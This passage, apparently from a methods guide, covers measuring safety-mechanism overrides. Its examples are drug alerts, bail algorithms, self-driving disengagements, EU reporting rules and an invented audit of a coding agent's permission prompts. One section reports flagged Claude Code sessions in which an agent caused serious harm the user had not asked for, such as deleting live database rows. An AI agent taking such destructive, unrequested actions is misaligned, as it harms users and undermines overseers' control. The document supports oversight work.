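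The difference is based on few events. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of those led to an event. The two rates fit these totals only if they exclude overrides after which the patient never got the drug. That implies about 13 events among roughly 80 inappropriate overrides, and 43 among the others. The researchers report an odds ratio of 6.1, with an interval of 4.6 to 7.7. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates. With so few events, the interval should be much wider, roughly 3.5 to 13.

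The comparison is also flawed because it does not separate the drug's effect from the patient's condition beforehand. In 36 of the 50 serious events, the patient had a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The reviewers counted a corrected QT above 500 milliseconds as an event, but the criteria for an appropriate override also took account of the patient's QT before the drug. A patient who started near the limit was therefore more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to cross the limit, even if the drug made no difference. In the one life-threatening event, the patient's QT was already 535 milliseconds on admission. After a doctor overrode an alert about two drugs, the patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers called the drugs a possible cause. They considered only 4 of the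 56 events definite results of a drug.

The study is good evidence that the pharmacists' criteria identified the riskier overrides. It cannot show how many events the doctors would have prevented by accepting the alerts, because it includes no accepted alerts. Follow-up also ended when patients left hospital, and muscle damage from simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that triggered many of the alerts, usually takes longer than an intensive care stay to appear.

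The number of harms found also depends on how hard researchers look. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes an earlier retrospective study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified only seven adverse events. A publisher who reports harm after overrides should therefore say who looked for it, in which records and for how long.

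### Judges who differ in strictness

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case whose outcome stays unseen under one decision-maker might have had a visible outcome under another. If reviewers receive their cases at random, they all get the same mix on average, so the outcomes seen under lenient reviewers can help to estimate those that strict reviewers leave unseen.

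Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this idea to study 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 with the help of an algorithm that scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or rearrest. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and the judges released 54% of those defendants. They also detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues count both as overrides, which gives an override rate of 18%.

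Misconduct can be observed only among released defendants. To estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For instance, if judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, a straight line reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. The researchers repeated this for defendants below each of a range of risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who was merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

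After adjusting for chance, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the margin of error is about 28 points either way. Judges who overrode the algorithm more often were not significantly better or worse than the others, so no one could have identified the good judges from their override rates.

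The estimates for the unseen group itself are much shakier. Angelova and colleagues put the misconduct rate at 14.7% if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who did go free. The detained defendants' rate would then have been

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 = 8.8%

which suggests that the judges had detained people who were safer than the ones they released. But an error of one point in the 14.7% changes the answer by about six points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 20%. With a more flexible line in place of the straight one, the researchers' estimate for everyone falls to 13.5%, and the figure for detained defendants falls to about 2%.

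The main result holds up better. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the full range of possible outcomes beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, and allowing for any outcome among detained defendants, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. To check whether the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing the most serious crimes, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the share was 91%.

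Developers using a coding agent do not receive commands at random, so this method would not work on their approvals. A company with a central review team could assign cases randomly and use it. Where people override 97% of prompts, the outcomes of the other 3% are unseen. Dangerous commands may make up less than 3% of cases, so most of them could be in that unseen group.

### Showing the warning at random

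A randomised trial can measure what a warning changes even though half of the outcomes stay hidden. Call a case dangerous if it would end in harm without the protective action, and assume that the action always prevents that harm. In each group of the trial,

unnecessary protective actions = protective actions − (dangerous cases − harms that occurred)

Nobody knows the number of dangerous cases, but random assignment makes their share the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group from the other. Suppose that with the warning, people take the protective action in 30% of cases and 10% of cases end in harm. Without the warning, the figures are 25% and 12%. If *D*% of cases are dangerous, people take unnecessary action in (40 − *D*)% of cases with the warning and (37 − *D*)% without it. Whatever *D* is, the warning has reduced harm by 2 percentage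 points and increased unnecessary actions by 3 percentage points.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved a general version of this result and applied it to interim data from the Dane County bail trial. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. When the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge released the defendant without cash bail in 195 of 344 cases (57%) if the judge could not see the recommendation, and in 162 of 335 (48%) if the judge could. The judge's error rate did not change detectably, but a court that published only override rates could have presented the drop as progress. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of such tools, likewise concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

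The trial also seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the algorithm on its own would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm was stricter, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when deciding alone. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. The trial could only estimate a range for the algorithm's performance, because the algorithm never made the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was preferable.

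The method requires that showing the warning affects the outcome only by influencing the decision. Like any trial that randomises by case, it also requires that one case does not affect the next.

Ethics also limits what a trial can do, and the protective action may itself cause harm. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians in the trial group responded as the designers wanted to 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, so the alert succeeded by that measure. But after six months the university's review board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None of them came to harm.

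A safer design leaves the mechanism switched on for everyone and sends a random half of the overrides to a second reviewer, who can restore the protective action while it can still prevent harm. The difference in harm between the two halves is the effect of the second review. This design is hard to carry out because it needs many overrides. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 3% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about 1,500 overrides. If harm follows only 1 override in 1,000, detecting a fall by half takes about 47,000 in each half.

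### Predicting or simulating the other choice

An analyst who cannot run a trial may try to predict the missing outcomes from similar cases, but can judge similarity only from the recorded data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only on the assumption that the recorded data account for which outcomes are visible. If the decision-maker also saw something that the data leave out, as when a nurse accepts an alert because the patient looks grey, the paper gives only a range.

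Another method is to simulate the event itself instead of comparing it with similar cases. When a test driver takes over from a self-driving car, nobody finds out what the car would have done. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, engineers at the self-driving company Waymo simulate it, starting from the recorded behaviour of all the vehicles up to the takeover. Waymo concedes that this cannot predict exactly what would have happened. The simulation relies on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, and these become less reliable with every second. The estimate that the Boeing 737 would have passed 600 feet from the other aircraft if its pilot had climbed is the same kind of calculation, but it is fairly reliable because it covers only a few seconds.

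Software allows a more faithful test. A company can run a refused command in a disposable copy of the project and see what it deletes. The copy will not show the effects of emailing a customer or changing a live database, which are among the cases that matter most.

### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published one comparison of real outcomes for a coding agent with manual approval and in auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions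 with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity cut-off that Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The invented figures below show how these percentages could arise even if the two modes were equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
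| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

If the pipeline catches the same share of harmful sessions in both modes, auto mode is safer per session unless its sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often. That could happen if blocked commands make a session more likely to be flagged, but then the lower percentage would partly reflect real protection, since a blocked command does no damage. If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions less often, the true gap is wider than the published one. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so a reader cannot tell which of these applies or whether chance could explain the gap. Chance could explain it if there were 100 flagged sessions in each mode, but not if there were 1,000.

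Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode did not become the default until August, so those who used it in May and June had mostly opted in, and they may have been more skilled or doing different work. Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions manually for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who agree would do their most dangerous work under manual approval, so serious harm would be more common there even if they reviewed every action well. Longer sessions could bias the comparison the other way, since auto mode lets the agent work longer, which gives it more chances to do damage. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a standing permission, without anyone seeing a prompt.

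The grading model also makes errors. If it wrongly reported serious harm in 1% of sessions in both modes, the real figures would be about 5.3% and 1.4%, and the true ratio would be higher than the published one. Errors that differ between the modes are worse. A transcript can reveal which mode the user was in, and a model might treat a user's approval of a command as a request for it, which would make manual approval look safer than it was. Human judges could check for this by grading a sample of sessions with the prompts and denials removed.

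Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. That may well be true, given how badly people did in its test with planted commands, but the flagged sessions add only modest support. Anthropic could have run a much stronger test by changing the default for randomly chosen accounts first, then comparing all of those accounts with all the others, whichever mode their users picked. Graders would also need to review a random sample of unflagged sessions to find harm that the pipeline missed.

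### What an outcome figure can claim

The wording of a published figure should match the study design behind it. Experts can judge whether an override was reasonable without knowing the outcome, but a claim that overrides did harm, or that a mechanism prevented harm, needs outcome data.

| Design | Strongest claim it supports | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of overrides | Harm followed a given share of overrides | A thorough search and a long enough follow-up |
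| Appropriate and inappropriate overrides compared | Harm was more common after overrides that judges faulted | Criteria that do not overlap with the definition of harm |
| Reviewers of differing strictness | Reviewers as a group did better or worse than the mechanism would have | Random assignment of cases, and a sound estimate beyond the most lenient reviewer |
| Simulation | Harm would have occurred in a given share of simulated cases | The model of how people and systems would have reacted |
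| Randomised trial | The warning, or the second review, changed the rate of harm by a given amount | Enough cases, and no influence of one case on the next |
| Flagged cases, with modes chosen by users | Harm was more common among flagged cases in one mode | Consistent grading; it supports no claim about cause |

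## What regulators have asked firms to report

Most of the figures discussed so far are public because a company or hospital chose to release them. A regulator can instead require firms to report figures and define what those figures must count. California did this for self-driving cars for more than a decade, then concluded in April 2026 that the number it collected was a poor measure of safety.

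### Disengagements in California

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. Until 2026, each company had to report every year how far its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a *disengagement* as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

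These two reasons mean nearly opposite things. A car's safety mechanism has triggered when the car detects a fault and hands over control, but not when a driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to hit a cyclist. In that case the driver has caught a danger that the mechanism missed. A car that gets better at detecting its own faults should produce more disengagements of the first kind and fewer of the second, so the total could rise or fall. Neither kind is an override of a safety mechanism, because the driver is taking over from the car's ordinary driving rather than cancelling a protective action.

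An early report from Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, shows how much the distinction matters. Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* reports 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, drivers initiated 69 of them for safety reasons, and only 13 of those 69 kept the car from touching another object.

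| Events counted | Number | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| All disengagements | 341 | 0.80 |
| Initiated by the driver for safety | 69 | 0.16 |
| Driver prevented contact | 13 | 0.03 |

The first rate is 26 times the last, for the same cars on the same roads. Even the system-initiated disengagements are hard to interpret. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith asks in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* whether Waymo's cars could have handled some of them on their own, for example by pulling over.

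The reports also had large gaps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the driving that companies could leave out: on private roads, in other states, in simulations, and under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. The deployment exemption mattered more each year, and by the end the reports probably omitted most of the self-driving on California's roads. Test cars covered about 9 million miles in the final reporting year. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

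### Three companies in 2019

Companies complained most about the comparison drawn from the 2019 reports. The rates for Waymo and General Motors-backed Cruise come from Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles*. Aurora's rate comes from *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, by its chief executive, Urmson (2020). The counts in the last column follow from the rates and the mileage.

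| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Disengagements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | about 110 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | about 68 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | about 142 |

Chance could easily explain the gap between Waymo and Cruise. With so few events, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 0.8 to 1.5. Chance cannot explain Aurora's rate, which is 139 times Waymo's, but at least three things other than a worse car could explain it.

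Disengagement rates are hard to compare when companies test on different routes. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Aurora also drove in suburbs and on freeways, as Claims Journal (2020) reports. If city streets cause more disengagements, Cruise's car may have been better than Waymo's despite its slightly higher rate. Aurora did most of its testing in simulation and used real roads to collect data in increasingly complex places. Urmson reports that its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians in a typical mile as in 2018, yet its disengagement rate per mile fell from 11.5 to 10.6. Its rate per pedestrian fell by roughly 90%.

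Disengagement counts also depend on how cautious drivers are. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt says drivers sometimes took over to be careful or as a courtesy to other road users. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical.

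California's rule covered takeovers that safe operation "requires", and each company judged for itself which ones those were. If a driver switched to manual control before a difficult junction, as planned, the takeover wasn't counted. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the statistic messy because different teams report different things.

Disengagement rates are even harder to interpret when a company drives few miles. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019 while sharply cutting its test driving, and the two rates don't show whether the car, the roads or the counting had changed. Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip with no disengagements, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one every four miles.

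### The case against the figure and the case for it

Companies cited their disengagement rates when the numbers made them look good. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in 2018 and, according to Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain*, told reporters that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology. Its rate had improved again, so it was not hiding bad news. The later position is closer to the truth, because a falling rate at one company can be a sign of progress only if its routes, instructions and definitions stay the same.

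The DMV said that the disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies. The argument for keeping them was that no alternative existed. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Consumer Watchdog, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, described them and the crash reports as the public's window into the technology. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of the companies' objections were valid and others disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

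The public would have learned less from the alternatives that executives proposed. Vogt wanted companies and regulators to review large amounts of video, and Urmson wanted regular conversations between companies and agencies. These might inform a regulator well, but they don't produce a figure that an outsider can check. If a number mixes several kinds of event, it is better to publish a separate count for each kind, as Google did in its early breakdown.

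### What replaced disengagements

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that end disengagement reports and require companies to report three other kinds of event, along with crashes and miles driven (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

- A *system failure* is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. (The full legal name is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".) In tests with a driver, companies report it when the driver takes over in response.
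- A *vehicle immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- A *braking event* is braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a total loss of speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

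According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency made the change because it accepted companies' argument that drivers often disengage the automated system for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. It also raised the threshold for reporting braking events so that reports of harmless, and even sensible, braking would not mislead the public.

The DMV says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the definition in the regulations covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Perhaps companies reported more than they had to. If so, a clearer definition might have solved much of the problem.

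The new reports have several advantages. Companies file them monthly and must give each event's date, time and coordinates. Companies with commercial services now also have to report system failures, immobilizations and mileage, none of which appeared in the disengagement reports. Immobilization reports must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The table compares the old and new rules for some typical events.

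| Event | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the test driver takes over | Reported | Reported as a system failure |
| The car misjudges a cyclist and the test driver takes over | Reported | Unclear |
| The test driver takes over to be polite | Not required | Not required |
| A driverless taxi in commercial service gets stuck and needs towing | Not required | Reported as an immobilization |
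| A test car brakes hard by itself on a fast road | Not required | Reported as a braking event |

The second row is the most important. A car may misjudge a cyclist without any malfunction, since its sensors and software may be working as designed. The new form lists software issues and the actions of other road users among the possible causes, which suggests a broad reading of "failure", but a company could reasonably choose a narrow one. If the driver then prevents the collision, there is no crash to report, and there may be no braking event either, because those count only while the car is driving itself. The 13 cases in which Google's drivers prevented contact are probably the most informative events in its report, but they might go unreported under the new rules.

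Removing polite and routine takeovers from the reports loses little, but removing those that prevented harm takes away the main public evidence of what the car's own safety mechanism misses. The DMV can still ask a company about a particular incident, but only if it has heard of it. It could have kept safety takeovers as a separate category and required companies to save the recording of each one, so that an inspector could check the classification.

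### How often driverless cars ask for help

Waymo's driverless cars can send questions to remote assistants, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can accept or reject the suggestion. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles ask for such help and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles ask, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

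Their reasons varied. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies. May Mobility objected that companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead, the same complaint made about disengagements. Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests is a trade secret and "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. It said that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

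The first explanation is a good reason to publish three numbers instead of the number of requests alone: requests sent, requests answered, and answers that changed the car's plan. The second explanation undermines Waymo's claim, because a rate that falls as the system improves is some evidence of its performance. The commercial objection is more serious, since competitors could learn from a breakdown by city or type of problem, but they would learn much less from one annual figure for the whole fleet.

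Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive over 4 million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about every 43 vehicles, too few to drive the whole fleet remotely all the time. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so they can give each ride less than two minutes of help on average.

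Below that ceiling, almost any rate is possible. If an answer takes 30 seconds, assistants who were busy all the time would answer a request about every 3 miles driven, and assistants who were busy 5% of the time would answer one about every 57 miles. The staffing figure fits both cases. A request rate would show which is closer to the truth, and whether the cars were becoming more independent or Waymo was hiring fewer people per car.

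Neither average would show what happens in an emergency. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent a spike of requests about dead traffic lights and the backlog left cars blocking traffic. To judge that risk, a regulator would need the longest waiting times and the number of requests in the busiest hour.

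A rate of requests would not show whether the assistants' answers were right, either. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. In *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026), Phil Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says Waymo's claims lack continuing independent oversight. An independent reviewer could check a sample of answers and publish the error rate without revealing much about the software.

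Motional's reply gives percentages without totals, which establish little. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, which Motional attributes to better software. That explanation is plausible, but the share would fall by the same amount if obstacle requests stayed at 90 and all other requests rose from 10 to 1,410.

### Logs and override powers under the EU's AI Act

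The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to keep records and allow people to intervene. It does not require firms to publish how often safety mechanisms trigger or how often people override them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and allow the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any automatic logs it controls for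 at least six months.

None of these articles requires anyone to publish, or even calculate, an override rate. Article 12 also does not list people's responses among the events that every log must contain. Its detailed list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A company could therefore lawfully log a hiring system's recommendations without recording whether recruiters rejected them. Six months of logs may also be too little to compare behaviour before and after a change in the system.

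The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so a company should take its deadline from the latest consolidated text.

### The data protection supervisor's checklist

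The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gave more practical advice in its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance, but it comes closer than the AI Act to describing a system that could produce useful figures.

The checklist suggests that institutions set indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and report them to management. They should record and analyse every override, measure reaction times, and limit each operator's workload per shift. Auditors should examine a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. The checklist also recommends regularly inserting anomalies, a form of seeded case, and measuring how accurately and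 quickly operators respond.

Pairing override frequency with error detection is sensible, because override frequency is ambiguous on its own. Sampling 10% of the logs is less sensible, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on their share of the total. An office with 100 decisions would examine 10, which is too few to find a rare error, while an office with a million would examine 100,000, far more than it needs.

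The checklist also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until its developers have fixed it. This is good advice if the interventions correct real errors, but readers cannot tell whether they do from the override frequency alone.

### Error rates and reversals under the Digital Services Act

EU law requires some published figures on automated decisions in another field, content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must report on their moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest. Platforms that use software to moderate must describe its purpose and safeguards and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break accuracy down by official EU language, which can reveal software that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

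Platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. If removing a post is the protective action, the platform overrides it by restoring the post after the user complains. A common European Commission template applies to data collected since July 2025, which makes reports easier to compare than when each platform chose its own format.

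The number of reversals is still a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose software removes 1,000,000 posts, users complain about 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000. Reversals are then 40% of complaints but 0.8% of removals. As an estimate of the software's error rate, 40% is probably too high, because people are more likely to complain when they think they are right. The 0.8% figure is probably too low, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never complain. Having independent reviewers judge samples of removed posts and of posts left up would give better evidence.

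The Act itself does not prescribe a formula for the error rate. A platform could report the share of its removals that were wrong or its false positive rate, which would usually be far smaller. Readers therefore need to know which measure a platform used, even when every platform fills in the same template.

### When a published rate discourages intervention

A published rate can change the behaviour it measures. Urmson told Claims Journal that when a company or the public judges cars by their disengagement rate, test drivers feel pressure not to intervene. Vogt argued that the rate led companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. Both men ran companies that disliked the reports, but simple arithmetic shows that the incentive they describe is real.

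Suppose a test driver faces 100 doubtful moments in a month, 5 of which will end in a collision unless the driver acts. A driver who takes over every time has 100 disengagements and no collisions. A driver under pressure takes over only in the 40 that look worst, which include 4 of the 5. The published disengagement rate falls by 60%, but one collision occurs. Because collisions are rare, the company may see several months of better figures before the first collision.

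California's new measures create incentives too. A car counts as immobilized if an employee drives it away after five minutes, but not if it blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives away on a remote assistant's advice. A company that wants a low count might therefore wait too long before sending someone. The braking threshold could likewise encourage companies to make their cars brake slightly too gently. In content moderation, a platform can reduce its reversals by making it harder to complain or by rejecting more complaints.

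The risk that people will hold back from intervening is greatest when they are judged by how often they intervene. Google told regulators that it tested its cars to learn about its software, not to minimise disengagements, which is the right instruction to give a test driver. An employer can support that instruction by keeping takeover counts out of drivers' pay and appraisals, and by having someone else classify each takeover from the recording. Regulators can help by asking for crashes and prevented collisions as well as takeovers, so that a company gains little from a fall in takeovers if its drivers have stopped preventing accidents.

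## Drawing up the published table

A company that publishes figures on a safety mechanism has to show separately how much activity there was, how often the mechanism triggered, how people responded and how often they were right. The example below builds such a report from invented figures for one quarter at an imaginary company whose developers use a coding agent.

### The log and the audit

The company's agents took 2,000,000 actions. The mechanism checked 150,000 of them and exempted the other 1,850,000. Of the checked actions, 3,000 triggered a prompt. Developers approved 2,430 of these, which overrode the mechanism, and refused 270, which accepted its block. The remaining 300 prompts expired unanswered, so those actions stayed blocked. The override rate counts only the prompts developers answered, so it is 2,430 out of 2,700, or 90%.

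Independent judges then examine a random sample from each group, without seeing what the developer decided, and mark an action as dangerous if it should have been refused.

| Group | Actions | Judged | Found dangerous | Weight | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved | 2,430 | 300 | 6 | 8.1 | 48.6 |
| Refused | 270 | 100 | 80 | 2.7 | 216.0 |
| Expired | 300 | 50 | 5 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
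| Checked, no prompt | 147,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

The weight is the size of the group divided by the number judged, so the 6 dangerous approvals in the sample represent 48.6. The rest is addition and division:

warranted prompts = 48.6 + 216 + 30 = 294.6, or 9.8% of 3,000

warranted prompts overridden = 48.6 ÷ (48.6 + 216) = 18%

unwarranted prompts overridden = (2,430 − 48.6) ÷ (2,700 − 264.6) = 98%

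The last two lines leave out the expired prompts. Putting the results back into the override-rate equation gives 90% again, which checks the arithmetic.

*Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses the same weighting to audit the labels that an AI pipeline gave to 19,405 publications from two databases. It sampled each database in proportion to its size, so every judged publication had a weight of about 19 and the weighting made almost no difference. Weighting matters a lot in the invented quarter, because the judges examined 37% of the refusals but only 12% of the approvals. An analyst who added up the samples without weighting them would make the company look better in two ways. The share of prompts that were warranted would appear to be 91 out of 450, or 20%, which is twice the correct figure. The share of warranted prompts that developers overrode would appear to be 6 out of 86, or 7%, instead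 of 18%.

The 18% is still a rough estimate because it depends on only six approvals judged dangerous. The 95% interval for 6 out of 300 is 0.7% to 4.3%, or 18 to 105 dangerous approvals among all approvals. The share of warranted prompts overridden could therefore be between about 8% and 33%. If the judges had examined 1,000 approvals and found the same proportion dangerous, the range would be about 12% to 26%.

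### Dangerous actions that raised no prompt

The judges found one dangerous action among 5,000 that the mechanism had checked and let through. That represents 29.4 misses, so the estimated sensitivity among checked actions is 294.6 ÷ (294.6 + 29.4), or 91%.

One case is so little evidence that the exact binomial method gives a range of 1 to 164 misses, or a sensitivity between 64% and over 99%. This assumes that the count of 295 warranted prompts is exact. Allowing for uncertainty in that count lowers the bottom of the sensitivity range to about 60%.

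Judging more prompts would not have removed the need for this sampling. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels on flagged items alone put no useful upper limit on the number of misses. Two companies could have identical prompts and identical judgements of them, even if every unflagged action was harmless at one and dangerous at the other. An analyst who examined only the prompts would see the same data at both, so any upper limit that holds for both must allow for all 147,000 unflagged actions being dangerous.

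Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method assumes that the judges make no mistakes. When dangerous actions are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false misses than real ones. A judge who wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 harmless actions dangerous would report about five false misses in a sample of 5,000, which the weighting would scale up to 147. A second judge should therefore confirm every miss. The method also requires the mechanism to be finalized before anyone sees the labels. If the company's engineers use the missed action to improve the classifier, they need a fresh sample to measure the new version.

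### The 1,850,000 unchecked actions

Nobody judged any of the exempt actions, so the 91% does not apply to them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a sampling interval from *identification bounds*, which are the limits that follow from the observed labels alone. For the approvals, the judges found 6 dangerous cases and left 2,130 unjudged, so the identification bounds are 6 and 2,136. Random sampling lets the analyst narrow that range to between 18 and 105. The exempt actions were not sampled, so the analyst can say only that between 0 and 1,850,000 of them were dangerous.

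The company presumably exempted these actions because it thought them safe, and most probably were. But there are so many that even a tiny share of dangerous ones would change the result. If 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be 185 more misses, and the mechanism would have triggered on 58% of all dangerous actions instead of 91%. At 1 in 1,000, it would have triggered on 14%. In Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code, exempt actions accounted for nearly half of the misses.

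A modest sample would rule out the worst possibilities. If judges examined 5,000 unchecked actions and found none dangerous, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,100 of all its unchecked actions were dangerous. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 55,000 judgements. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about where the dangerous cases are. Until the company has judged a sample, it should write "not measured" in the table, because readers could mistake a blank for a zero.

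### The finished table

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

| Invented quarter, edition 1 | Count | Rate |
|---|---:|---|
| **Exposure** | | |
| Agent actions | 2,000,000 | |
| Checked by the mechanism | 150,000 | 7.5% of actions |
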